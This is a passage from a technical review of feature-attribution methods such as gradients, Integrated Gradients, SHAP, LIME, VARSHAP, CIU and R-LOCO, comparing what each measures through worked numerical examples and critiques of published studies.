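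For LIME without bins, she would multiply each score by her standardised value. With bins, multiplying makes the result worse because the binned score already includes a rough version of the value, which is then counted twice. For values of 0.70 and 3.00, the products are 2.4 and 10.2, whereas the contributions relative to zero are 1.4 and 6.

A constant contribution is correct under saturation, even by the standards of the objection. The capped feature has an Integrated Gradients score of 1 at every value above its cap. The output doesn't change there either, so the second step of the argument doesn't apply.

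But the score doesn't show how far the feature is from the point where the output would change. Suppose the cap is at 1 and two people have values of 1.1 and 10. If both values fall by 0.5, the first person's output falls by 0.4 and the second person's stays the same. Both had a contribution of 1 and a slope of 0 beforehand, so neither kind of score would have shown that the first person's output was closer to changing. The flat scores in the threshold experiment also didn't show the distance to the threshold. A reader who needs to know how easily a prediction could change has to find that distance another way.

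### Weak dependence

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) note that people commonly explain a linear model by showing its weights, which are the same for every input. They therefore require that a piecewise-linear model's scores stay constant within each linear region, depending only on the weights and intercept of that region's formula. They call this property weak dependence on the input, because the datapoint still affects the scores by determining which region applies. Raw gradients have this property.

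Weak dependence conflicts with completeness in its usual sense, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a fixed baseline. Scores that are constant within a region have a constant sum there, but the output changes unless the region is flat. The conflict arises even in a linear model.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result with a looser definition of completeness. Under their definition, scores are complete if some formula can recover the output from the scores and the feature values together, even if the scores don't add up to anything. In the version with a baseline, the formula must recover the difference between two outputs from the scores and values at both points. The loan applicant combines scores and values in this way when she applies the weights to the entries on her form.

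Their proof is a counting argument. With D features, a region's formula has D weights and an intercept, or D + 1 numbers, but there are only D scores, so different formulas must share the same scores. For example, the gradient is (3, 2) for both 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 5 and 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 7, so the gradient and the feature values aren't enough to determine the output. A baseline in the same region solves this, because the intercept cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. If the baseline is in another region, the difference between the two intercepts remains, and the scores don't include it.

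Slopes at the baseline and the datapoint don't determine how much a feature contributes. With a baseline of 0 and a datapoint of 10, the function min(x, c), which equals x up to a cap at c, has a slope of 1 at the baseline and 0 at the datapoint for any cap between them. Models with caps of 1 and 5 therefore have the same two slopes, but the feature contributes 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The applicant's method of multiplying weights by distances gives 0 for both.

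The counting step assumes that the scores vary continuously with the model's weights, which the proof doesn't state. Without this assumption, one could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, but nobody could read such a score, so the gap is only a technicality. The exceptions that Srinivas and Fleuret list matter more. The conflict disappears for linear models, for ReLU networks without bias terms (where the slopes times the feature values always add up to the output), and when the baseline and datapoint are in the same region. Outside these cases, a reader can't in general reconstruct contributions from constant slopes, even with all the feature values.

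### Three points with the same formula

To show that completeness also has a drawback, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. They compute Integrated Gradients at three points where the second formula applies, using a baseline of zero.

| Datapoint | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
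| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

Half of the path to (2, 2) lies in each region. The average slope is therefore (1 + 3)/2 = 2 in both x1 and x2, and multiplying by each feature's change of 2 gives both a score of 4. Two-thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the first region, where x2 has the larger slope, so x2 scores higher. Only a quarter of the path to (4, 4) lies in that region, so x1 scores higher.

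Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at the first two points counter-intuitive, because the output is more sensitive to x1 than to x2 at all three points. Their complaint is fair if the scores are supposed to measure sensitivity, but the scores are correct as measures of contribution.

The easiest way to see this is to repair the function, which jumps to zero whenever only one feature is above 1. Those jumps don't affect the three points in the table, whose paths run along the diagonal, but they make Integrated Gradients incomplete elsewhere. The following function agrees with the original wherever both features are at most 1 or both are above 1, and it has no jumps:

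f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) + 3·x2 − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

The model is additive. The first unit of x1 adds 1 to the output and every later unit adds 3, while the first unit of x2 adds 3 and every later unit adds 1. At (1.5, 1.5), x1 has added 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and x2 has added 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. These are their Integrated Gradients scores, and resetting either feature to zero would lower the output by its score. x2 has therefore added more so far, but increasing x1 further would add more than increasing x2 by the same amount. The constant gradient of (3, 1) and the varying Integrated Gradients scores are both correct, because the gradient measures the effect of further increases and the scores measure what each feature has already added.

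Srinivas and Fleuret propose avoiding the conflict by scoring the network's bias terms as well as its inputs. These "full-gradients" stay constant within a region, and together with the input values they recover the output exactly, without a baseline. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets zero and the constant 1 at the front gets the whole output. This is exact, but an explanation that credits a constant inside the network would be little help to a loan applicant who wants to know which of her circumstances mattered.

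### The case for gradient scores

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, argue that the gradient should be the preferred method when the features are continuous and the model is differentiable. Their first requirement is that each score has the right sign. If a feature's score is positive, a small increase in the feature should raise the predicted probability and a small decrease should lower it, with the opposite for a negative score. The gradient meets this requirement at every datapoint, and no other method that meets it can give a score with the opposite sign to the gradient. If the probability never falls as a feature increases, or never rises as it increases, a non-zero gradient has the right sign for changes of any size.

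For other models, no score can be right for changes of every size. Potyka and colleagues consider a detector of unusual values, C(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x²)). Its output is 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.5 at x = 0, and rises to 0.73 at x = 1. Small increases from x = −0.5 lower the output and large ones raise it, so a score with a single sign can be right only for small enough changes.

The requirement on signs doesn't restrict scores of zero, so a method that always returned zero would pass. A second requirement rules this out. When the features change by a small amount, the change in the output must equal the sum of each feature's score times its change, up to an error that shrinks faster than the changes themselves. Potyka and colleagues prove that only the gradient satisfies this. The proof is sound, but the requirement is the textbook definition of a derivative, so the result is a reason to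 use the gradient if we want scores that predict the effects of small changes. They acknowledge that whether we should want such scores is "a philosophical question".

Their experiments have the same limitation. They trained logistic regression models on three datasets and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by the model's weights. The average rank correlation was 1 for the gradient, between 0.976 and 1 for LIME, and between −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. They conclude that SHAP doesn't seem to capture the model's behaviour at all. But a SHAP score depends on how far the feature is from its average, so a feature with a large positive weight gets a negative score in a patient whose value is below average. We should therefore expect low correlations with the weights from a method that correctly measures each feature's contribution. LIME's default binning would also produce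 negative scores for low values of features with positive weights, so its high correlations suggest that binning was turned off.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) argue more modestly in *S-LIME* that, without a reference input, gradient-based explanations are desirable because their scores have a well-defined meaning: each is the feature's contribution to the output's rate of change at the datapoint. This leaves room for other methods when there is a natural reference, such as an average applicant.

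Gaudel and colleagues' method, s-LIME, draws its samples from a distribution centred on the datapoint, and its scores approach the gradient as that distribution narrows. Ordinary LIME draws its samples first and then weights them with a kernel. If the kernel is very narrow, almost all the weight falls on the datapoint itself and the linear model has nothing to fit. On a dataset of wines, with binning off, Gaudel and colleagues found that LIME returned zero for every feature at a kernel width of 0.1, but not at 0.75 or 100. Scores that are constant for this reason contain no information about the model being explained.

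Gaudel and colleagues also concede that the true gradient can be useless. A random forest's output is flat except where it jumps, so s-LIME with a narrow distribution gives every feature a constant score of zero, which is correct as a measure of sensitivity. They describe these scores as mathematically consistent but too local to be useful, and recommend a wider distribution or a rule-based explanation.

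### What complete scores cannot reveal

Gradients can't recover contributions, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, contributions can't show what would happen if a feature changed.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls, or whether it changes or stays flat, as a feature moves within some distance of its present value. She has only the feature scores from a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. (Linear here means that in an additive model, each feature gets the score its own function would get by itself.) For either question, any rule she uses has one guaranteed success rate for models that behave the first way and another for models that behave the second way. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin already achieves 50%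 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee her a better combined rate.

The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the interval that the user asks about, and the baseline is at least sometimes out there. With a single baseline input, such as a black image, this only requires the baseline to be far enough from the datapoint.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and on linear models the standard methods do reveal the effects of changes.

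Two functions of one feature show the idea of the proof. Let p(x) = x, and let q(x) rise with a slope of 4 until x = 0.5 and then fall with a slope of −2. With a baseline of 0 and a datapoint of 1, both functions go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises p by 0.1 and lowers q by 0.2. Changing how steeply q rises before 0.5 can give the feature any score without changing q's slope at the datapoint. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to many features and to baselines drawn from a population.

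They conclude that a complete and linear method's scores can't even come close to depending only on the local formula, because a user could then extract information about the local slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, unlike these methods, the gradient can distinguish a model whose output hardly changes from one whose output changes noticeably, if the step is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model's curvature. For example, the function c·x² has a gradient of 0 at x = 0 for every c, but its output changes noticeably over any given step if c is large enough. Their proposition fixes the step size before the model is chosen, so it is true only if the model's curvature is limited.

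A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first considered simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, across a range of baselines, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they checked whether the scores showed how the output responded when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range.

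SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and a version of LIME that sampled near the datapoint did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method did much better than guessing, perhaps because the models were too complex for a slope to be informative over a distance that large.

Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, which was the mean after rescaling. The sign of the distance from the baseline probably explains part of this. A feature is never below its minimum, so the score always has the same sign as the average gradient. When the baseline is the mean, the score has the opposite sign to the average gradient for every value below the mean.

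These results show that a score that changes with the feature's value can mislead as badly as a constant one if the reader takes it as the answer to the other question. They don't show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are wrong about contributions. In the example above, x did add 1 to the output of q compared with a baseline of 0.

### An explanation of forecasting errors

*Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) reports a case in which LIME didn't meet its users' needs. Analysts at the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize wanted to know why a model that predicted store sales was sometimes far off. The model used 45 features and was accurate overall, but about 4% of its predictions had large errors. Lucic and colleagues reasoned that if LIME could explain these errors, it should pick out different features when the error was large.

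The paper counted how often each feature was among the five with the highest LIME scores for a prediction in the test set, and the results were almost the same for large errors as for reasonable ones. Advertising costs accounted for 18.8% of the top-five places when errors were large and 18.7% when they were reasonable, and the figures for the other features were similarly close. The paper describes these figures as percentages of predictions, but they must be shares of the top-five places. With five features per prediction, percentages of predictions would add up to 500%, and the eight features shown, which are the most frequent ones, add up to only 95%. Advertising costs were therefore among the top five for about 94% of predictions, with or without a large error.

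Another reason Lucic and colleagues rejected LIME was that its linear model only approximates the original one. Since sales were in the millions, the approximation added sizeable errors to the ones they wanted to explain. They also tried LIME explanations on some employees, who couldn't make sense of questions about prediction errors.

The comparison shows that lists of top features don't separate good forecasts from bad ones. It doesn't show that the scores were constant, because a feature can stay in the top five while its score changes size or sign. It also doesn't show that another attribution method would have done better. An error is the difference between the forecast and the actual sales, and an attribution method doesn't use the actual sales. Even perfect contributions might look the same for a store the model forecast correctly and one where something unexpected happened.

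Their replacement still uses LIME to select five features, but shows each feature's value next to the range of values that would lead to a reasonable prediction. In one example, a store had 9,628 contract hours, and the range was 4,140 to 6,565. All five values were out of range for 48% of predictions with large errors and 24% of the others. This supports the first step of the objection, because the information that helped was about the store's own values. But large errors are rare, so by these figures only about 8% of the predictions with all five values out of range had large errors.

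Lucic and colleagues tested the new explanations on 75 people. Those who saw them answered 81% of questions about the model's errors correctly. They agreed more often than a control group that they understood why the model makes large errors, but they did not trust the model more. The control group saw no explanations, so the experiment can show that these explanations are better than none, but not that they are better than LIME's.

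### Researchers who read scores as effects

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 77 of them (about 42.5%) treated feature scores as evidence about relationships in the world. In one of their examples, researchers took SHAP scores to indicate which smartphone features customers prefer.

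This reading requires two inferences, and either can be wrong. The first is from the score to the feature's effect on the model's output. Even for a linear model, a SHAP score can have the opposite sign to that effect. The second is from the model to the world. Even a perfect description of the model can be wrong about customers, because the model may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the one that matters.

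To test the combined inference, Wang and colleagues simulated datasets in which they knew every feature's true effect. They trained models on the data, computed SHAP and LIME explanations, and checked whether these implied the right direction for each effect and the right order of importance. The explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were badly wrong, even for models that predicted well. The main cause was correlation between features, which allows equally accurate models to rely on different ones. When the scores differed between such models, they were also less likely to match the truth, so comparing several models can help identify unreliable scores.

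The review shows how common the reading is among business papers that use these tools. It depends on the reviewers' judgement of what each paper meant, and it doesn't show that any particular conclusion was false. In the simulations, where the truth is known, the inference can fail even when the model is accurate. But the simulations don't show how many of the 77 papers reached wrong results. They also don't isolate the effect of constant scores, since a mismatch can come from the model as well as from the explanation. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

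## Choosing a method for the question being asked

A constant score is a fault only if the user wants to know something that changes with the feature's value. A user may want to know the effect of a small change in a feature, the feature's contribution relative to a reference, how far the feature is from a value that would change the output, or which features the model uses for inputs of this kind.

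| Question | Suitable methods | Does the result respond to the feature's value? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small change | Gradient, or a linear fit to nearby samples | Only where the slope changes | One forward and backward pass, or hundreds to thousands of model runs |
| Contribution relative to a reference | Integrated Gradients, SHAP | Usually, if the output does | Tens to hundreds of passes, or up to 2^m combinations of m features |
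| Distance to a change in the output | A sweep of one feature, or a search over several | Yes | About 100 model runs, or one optimisation per datapoint |
| Features in use in this region | Slopes, or average importance within a group of similar datapoints | No, by design | One pass, or one extra trained model per feature |

### The effect of a small change

For a model with useful slopes, the raw gradient measures the effect of a small change with the least computation. But few users care about infinitesimal changes. A linear fit to samples near the datapoint can measure the effect of steps of a chosen size. The software changes the features by random amounts, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model that predicts the output changes from the feature changes. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that no other list of scores predicts those output changes with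 a smaller average squared error. If the original model is linear, the fit returns its weights, so the scores stay constant when a feature's value changes, as the gradient does.

The fit can also detect a change a short distance away. For the feature capped at 1, slopes and contributions were the same at 1.1 as at 10. With steps drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the fit's score is about 0.35 at 1.1 and 0 at 10.

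The drawback is that the scores depend on the step size. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, computed LIME scores for a random forest trained on German credit records, using two kernel widths, one twice the other. About 20% of the scores changed sign.

Sampling noise can also make LIME scores misleading. *VARSHAP* tested LIME on the function |x1 + x2|, with a third feature that the function ignores. Near the corner at x1 + x2 = 0, LIME gave the third feature a substantial share of the total attribution. The slopes on the two sides of the corner probably cancelled, leaving scores for x1 and x2 so small that noise in the third score looked large by comparison. The paper attributes the result to LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear, but that assumption alone can't explain it, because LIME samples the third feature independently, so its expected score is zero.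 Averaging scores over repeated runs would show whether noise is the cause.

### VARSHAP

VARSHAP, the method the paper introduces, measures how much the model's output varies around the datapoint and divides that variance among the features. It adds random noise to every feature, with a variance proportional to that feature's variance in the training data. Then it fixes the features at their true values one at a time and records how much the variance of the output falls at each step. As in SHAP, a feature's score is an average over all possible orders, in this case the average drop in variance when that feature is fixed.

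For a linear model, the score of feature i is −wi² times the variance of the noise added to that feature, so it doesn't depend on the datapoint's value. Suppose a model adds $2,000 to the price of a flat for every square metre, and the noise in size has a standard deviation of 2.5 square metres. This noise gives the predicted price a standard deviation of $5,000, so the score for size is −25 million squared dollars, whatever the size of the flat. A model that subtracted $2,000 per square metre would give the same score, because squaring removes the sign of the weight.

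Like the gradient, VARSHAP therefore describes how strongly the output reacts to changes near the datapoint, but not whether it rises or falls. VARSHAP uses variance because it ignores constants added to the output, treats rises and falls alike, and adds up over independent sources of variation. The paper proves that squared deviation is the only continuous measure, up to scale, with these properties. But someone who wants to know whether a high income helped or hurt an application needs a measure that distinguishes rises from falls.

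In the paper's comparison of eight configurations of VARSHAP, SHAP and LIME, two versions of VARSHAP had the best average rank, 3.39, compared with 3.74 for SHAP with sampled background data. VARSHAP's advantage came mainly from measures of simplicity and stability, while SHAP ranked higher on most of the main measures of faithfulness to the model. One stability measure favors scores that change little when the input changes. VARSHAP ranked between 2.0 and 2.3 on it, and SHAP ranked 4.1. A score that never changed would do perfectly on this measure, so a high rank doesn't show that a method responds to a feature's value.

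### Contributions and the choice of reference

The simplest way to make a slope-based attribution reflect a feature's value is to multiply the slope by that value, or by the value's difference from a reference. Once the gradient is computed, the multiplication takes almost no compute. On a linear model with a reference of zero, gradient times input gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

On other models, multiplying the gradient by the input can fail in two ways. Under saturation, the product is close to zero however much the feature has contributed. The product can also stay constant while the output changes. If a model contains the term 2·ln(x), the slope is 2/x, and multiplying by x gives 2 at every value of x. This number is a useful measure of sensitivity, since it means that a 1% increase in x raises the output by about 0.02, but it doesn't measure what x contributed.

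Integrated Gradients avoids both failures but requires evaluating the gradient at many points. The user must still choose a baseline. According to Sarpong and Commey, earlier work found that zero and mean baselines can give scores with opposite signs for most features of the same input. They argue that this is correct behaviour as long as the researcher states the baseline, because the two baselines correspond to different questions. A refused applicant, for example, might want a comparison with the average applicant, with a typical approved applicant, or with her own application from last year.

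Another option is a counterfactual, a similar input that the model classifies differently. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses counterfactuals as baselines for medical data. The plain difference between a patient's data and the counterfactual shows which measurements differ, but not how much each one affected the model's output. Integrated Gradients with the paper's chosen baselines did better than this difference on almost every metric reported.

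A reference that moves with the datapoint can remove much of the score's dependence on the feature's value. Suppose a model computes 3·x1 + 2·x2 and the approval threshold is 25. The points (4, 0) and (0, 6) both have an output of 12, and their nearest counterfactuals by straight-line distance are (7, 2) and (3, 8). If these counterfactuals are the references, x1 is 3 below its reference value and x2 is 2 below in both cases. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both datapoints scores of −9 for x1 and −4 for x2, even though x1 is 4 in one and 0 in the other. On a linear model, these scores depend only on how far the output is from the threshold, and each feature's share of the total is the same for every datapoint.

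Straight paths also suit tabular data poorly, because the points between two real records may be meaningless. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the straight path with one that gradually shifts probability over values found in the data. This works even for tree models such as XGBoost, which have no useful gradients. The paper's results on tabular data are mixed, so for now the best reason to use the method is that it can handle models that Integrated Gradients can't.

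### Local Path Integration

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) choose references that resemble the datapoint. They run an image classifier on its training images, group the images whose outputs are similar, and split each group into smaller clusters. They then draw references using the images nearest the cluster centres as anchors. The score is the average Integrated Gradients score over references from the datapoint's own group, so computing it takes one Integrated Gradients run per reference.

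Yang and colleagues wanted scores with weak dependence, meaning that the scores stay constant within each linear region of the model. Completeness generally rules this out. They argue that choosing a reference from the datapoint's own region avoids the conflict, because the slopes along the path are then constant. The slopes are constant, but the score also depends on the datapoint's distance from the reference, which their proof omits.

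If the formula in the region is 3·x1 + x2 and the reference is (2, 2), the scores are 6 and 2 at (4, 4), but 6 and 1 at (4, 3). Yang and colleagues get a constant ratio of 3 to 1 in their example only because they assume both features are equally far from the reference.

This helps anyone who wants to measure a feature's contribution, because the scores still respond to the feature's value and the reference is more relevant than a black image. In tests on ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, the method did better than earlier methods that integrate along a path. However, two images with similar outputs may lie in different linear regions, so the slopes may still vary along the path.

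### Neighbourhood SHAP

Neighbourhood SHAP also compares the datapoint with similar ones, but it doesn't need slopes. Ordinary SHAP gives all background datapoints equal weight when it fills in the features not yet revealed. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues instead give each one the weight

exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is its distance from the datapoint, measured on the features not yet revealed, and σ is the bandwidth. The scores add up to the datapoint's output minus the weighted average output of its neighbours. If the output is above the population average but lower than at nearby inputs, a feature can therefore have a positive SHAP score and a negative Neighbourhood SHAP score.

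As the bandwidth goes to infinity, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary SHAP. As the bandwidth goes to zero, the method compares the datapoint only with near copies of itself, so all the scores approach zero.

For the model f(x) = 2x and a feature with a standard normal distribution, both limits follow from a simple formula. The weighted average of the neighbours' values is 2x/(σ² + 2), so the score is

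2x · σ²/(σ² + 2)

At σ = 1, this score is a third of the SHAP score. It is about 0.47 for a value of 0.70 and 2 for a value of 3.00, compared with SHAP scores of 1.4 and 6. The score still rises with the value, but it measures how unusual the value is among its neighbours.

With other data, the score can be constant. Suppose the feature's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. At σ = 1, the neighbours of a datapoint at −5 or 3 are spread symmetrically around it, so their average equals its value. The score is practically zero in both cases, although the outputs are −10 and 6 and the slope is 2. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the feature is irrelevant or that its value is typical of the neighbourhood.

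Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths. This requires no more model runs after the first SHAP calculation, because only the weights change. They also suggest adapting the bandwidth, because narrow bandwidths make the scores unstable where data are sparse. For example, the bandwidth could be wide enough that the nearest quarter of the background data carries no more than 75% of the weight.

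### The distance to a change in the output

None of the scores so far measures how far a feature must move to change a decision. For a linear model with output f(x) and a decision that changes at t, feature i must change by (t − f(x))/wi, where wi is the feature's weight. For example, the model 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 5 outputs 10 at (1, 1). If the decision changes at 16, x1 must rise by 2 from there, but only by 1 from (2, 1). The required change shrinks as the output approaches the threshold, while the slope for x1 stays at 3.

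For other models, one can run the model at, say, 100 values of the feature and look for the value nearest to the current one at which the decision changes. Ten more runs, each halving the interval that contains the change, locate it about a thousand times more precisely. A coarse grid can miss a narrow interval where the decision changes and then changes back.

If several features may change at once, the user needs a search for counterfactuals, which solves an optimisation problem for each datapoint. *GradCFA* (2026) combines such a search with feature attribution, and checks the attribution by fixing one feature at a time and searching again. In a credit approval dataset, fixing an applicant's record of prior default stopped the search from finding any counterfactual within its iteration limit. The search could have missed a solution, so changing the other features might still change the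 decision. Even so, the result suggests that advice about those features may be of little use to the applicant.

### Contextual Importance and Utility

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, distinguishes a feature's importance, which is how much changing it can change the outcome, from its influence, which depends on a reference. His method, Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), dates from the 1990s and reports two numbers for each feature. To calculate them, one varies the feature over its whole range, holds the others fixed, and notes the lowest and highest outputs, ymin and ymax:

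importance = (ymax − ymin) / (range of all possible outputs)

utility = (y − ymin) / (ymax − ymin)

where y is the output at the datapoint. (If a lower output is better, the utility is reversed.)

*Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) uses a sombrero-shaped function whose output ranges from −0.217 to 1. The output at the datapoint examined is 0.128. Varying x1 moves the output between −0.217 and 0.664, which gives x1 an importance of 0.724 and a utility of 0.392. Varying x2 moves it only between −0.091 and 0.128, which gives x2 an importance of 0.18 and a utility of 1. So x1 matters about four times as much as x2, but its current value is mediocre, while x2 already has the best possible value.

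A feature's importance does not depend on its own current value, whether or not the model is linear, because the calculation covers the feature's whole range. The utility score provides the information about the current value.

*Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) combines contextual importance and utility into a single influence score, calculated by multiplying the importance by the difference between the utility and a reference utility. If only one feature varies, ymin and ymax stay fixed, so changes in the influence score are proportional to changes in the output. The score is therefore constant exactly where the output is constant. This holds even if features interact, whereas Integrated Gradients guarantees it only for additive models.

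However, CIU does not satisfy completeness. Each feature gets full credit for its interactions with the others, so the influence scores don't add up to a useful total. A feature's importance also depends on the highest and lowest outputs, which may come from implausible combinations of values. The software tries 100 values per feature by default, so it could miss a narrow spike. CIU also doesn't measure distance, so in the capped feature example, the values 1.1 and 10 both have a utility of 1.

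Främling and colleagues found that CIU matched the model's behaviour better than LIME on several datasets, and better than SHAP on one. But they judged the methods by how well their scores agreed with the output curves of individual features. CIU's scores are calculated directly from those curves, so they were bound to agree with them.

The best argument for reporting importance separately is that every SHAP score can be zero for an average person, which Främling calls a "null explanation". A flat of average size gets a contribution of zero for size, even if size mainly determines the price, while CIU would still report a high importance for it.

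### Which features the model uses in this region

The motivating example in Amoukou and Brunel's paper is a model with two regimes:

f(x) = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0, and x3 + x4 if x6 > 0

A model has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a datapoint with a negative x6, changing x3 or x4 doesn't affect the output, yet SHAP can give both features non-zero scores.

This happens because SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can be revealed. In half of the orders, x3 comes before x6. The regime is still unknown and there is an even chance that x3 matters, so revealing x3 changes the expected output by x3/2. In the other orders, x6 comes first and revealing x3 changes nothing. The score for x3 is therefore x3/4. By the same reasoning, the score for x1 is three-quarters of x1.

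At x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.4, x3 = 0.8, x4 = 0 and x6 = −0.5, the scores for x1 and x3 are 0.15 and 0.2. The model doesn't use x3, yet x3 ranks above x1, which the model adds directly to the output. The score for x3 also changes with its value even though the output doesn't, which is the reverse of the usual complaint that scores stay constant when a feature's value changes.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that use a separate linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions. When features are independent, a feature's SHAP score adds up contributions from all the regions, including those that don't contain the datapoint. Another region's contribution is proportional to its formula's coefficient for the feature, the feature's distance from its mean, and the chance that the datapoint could still belong to that region when SHAP reveals the feature.

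The paper describes features such as x3 as irrelevant both locally and globally, but "globally irrelevant" here means only that the feature doesn't help define the boundaries between regions. If a feature also has a coefficient of zero in every region, the paper's formula gives it a SHAP score of zero. The theorem thus shows that SHAP can credit features that are irrelevant at the datapoint, not that it credits features the model never uses. Whether the credit is a mistake depends on the question. When half the comparison population is in the other regime, x3 can carry information about the output until x6 is known. But SHAP is a poor guide to which features are active for this datapoint.

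### R-LOCO

Their alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), calculates one list of scores for each group of datapoints on which the model behaves similarly:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn, to predict the outputs in a dataset.
2. For each datapoint, record how much the squared error increases when each feature is missing.
3. Group the datapoints for which these lists of increases are similar.
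4. Average the increases within each group. The averages are the scores of every member.
5. Assign a new datapoint to the group whose members are nearest to it, and give it that group's scores.

In the two-regime model, leaving out x1 when x6 is negative produces an error of x1, because the best guess for x1 is its mean, zero. The squared error, x1², averages 1/3. With perfect grouping, the scores for x1 to x6 are therefore (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) when x6 is negative and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) in the other regime.

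By design, R-LOCO gives every datapoint in the first regime an attribution of 1/3 for x1, whether x1 is 0.01 or 0.99. The increase for a single datapoint, x1², depends on the value of x1, but averaging removes that dependence. The result shows which features are relevant in the region, but not what effect the datapoint's own values had.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial models with known regimes, running each experiment 50 times. For each datapoint with k active features, they counted how many of those features were in the method's top k, leaving out the features that define the regimes. The table shows the percentage of active features found. LOCO is the version that averages over all datapoints without grouping them.

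| Method | Two linear regimes | Regimes with squares and roots | Regimes with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The 41% figure for SHAP is surprisingly low. Active features score three-quarters of their value and inactive ones only a quarter, so ranking exact SHAP scores by absolute size should find about 80% of the active features. Ranking them by signed value, which puts large negative scores last, would find about 47%. The paper says it used absolute values, but accidentally using signed ones could explain much of the gap. That mistake wouldn't affect R-LOCO, whose scores are rarely negative.

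The test also suits R-LOCO because it counts a feature as active even if it contributed very little. If x1 is 0.01, a method that measures contributions should rank it low. Still, R-LOCO's 97% is strong evidence that it can identify the active features when the regimes are distinct. With perfect grouping it scored 100%, 100% and 94%, so most of its errors came from the grouping.

Grouping can fail completely on some models. For example, f(x1, x2) = x2·sgn(x1) equals x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. Leaving out either feature increases the squared error by x2² in both regimes, so grouping cannot separate the regimes. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed errors to the lists before grouping.

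R-LOCO was also tested on real diabetes and housing data by setting the top-ranked features to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. It did best on the diabetes data and for the top three features on the housing data. Explaining the housing predictions took R-LOCO 0.03 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for SHAP and 35 for LIME, but R-LOCO first needed 34 seconds of training, so it saves time only when many explanations are needed.

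### How current methods compare on tabular data

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on artificial tables with 20 features and three classes. One was Katakam's own variant of gradient times input, also called AGOP-IxG. It first multiplies the gradient by a matrix built from the model's gradients on the training data, which strengthens the directions in which the model's output often changes and removes the weakest ones. It then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its mean. On a model with a single linear output, each feature's score is proportional to its weight wi times that distance, so the score changes with the feature's value. Katakam converted the scores of all five methods to absolute shares, which hides their signs.

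The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the correct ones, along with the running time for 1,000 datapoints.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

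AGOP-IxG did best on all three tasks, though it barely beat LIME on the first and SHAP on the second. Katakam defined the correct score as the slope times the feature's distance from its mean, so the benchmark favours methods that calculate scores this way. If a function saturated, the benchmark would count the correct contribution as an error.

The correct scores also describe the function that generated the data, not the network being explained. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted their training labels perfectly even though some labels were wrong, so they must have learned chance patterns in the training data, possibly through features that the true function ignores. A method that reflected this accurately would be rated lower.

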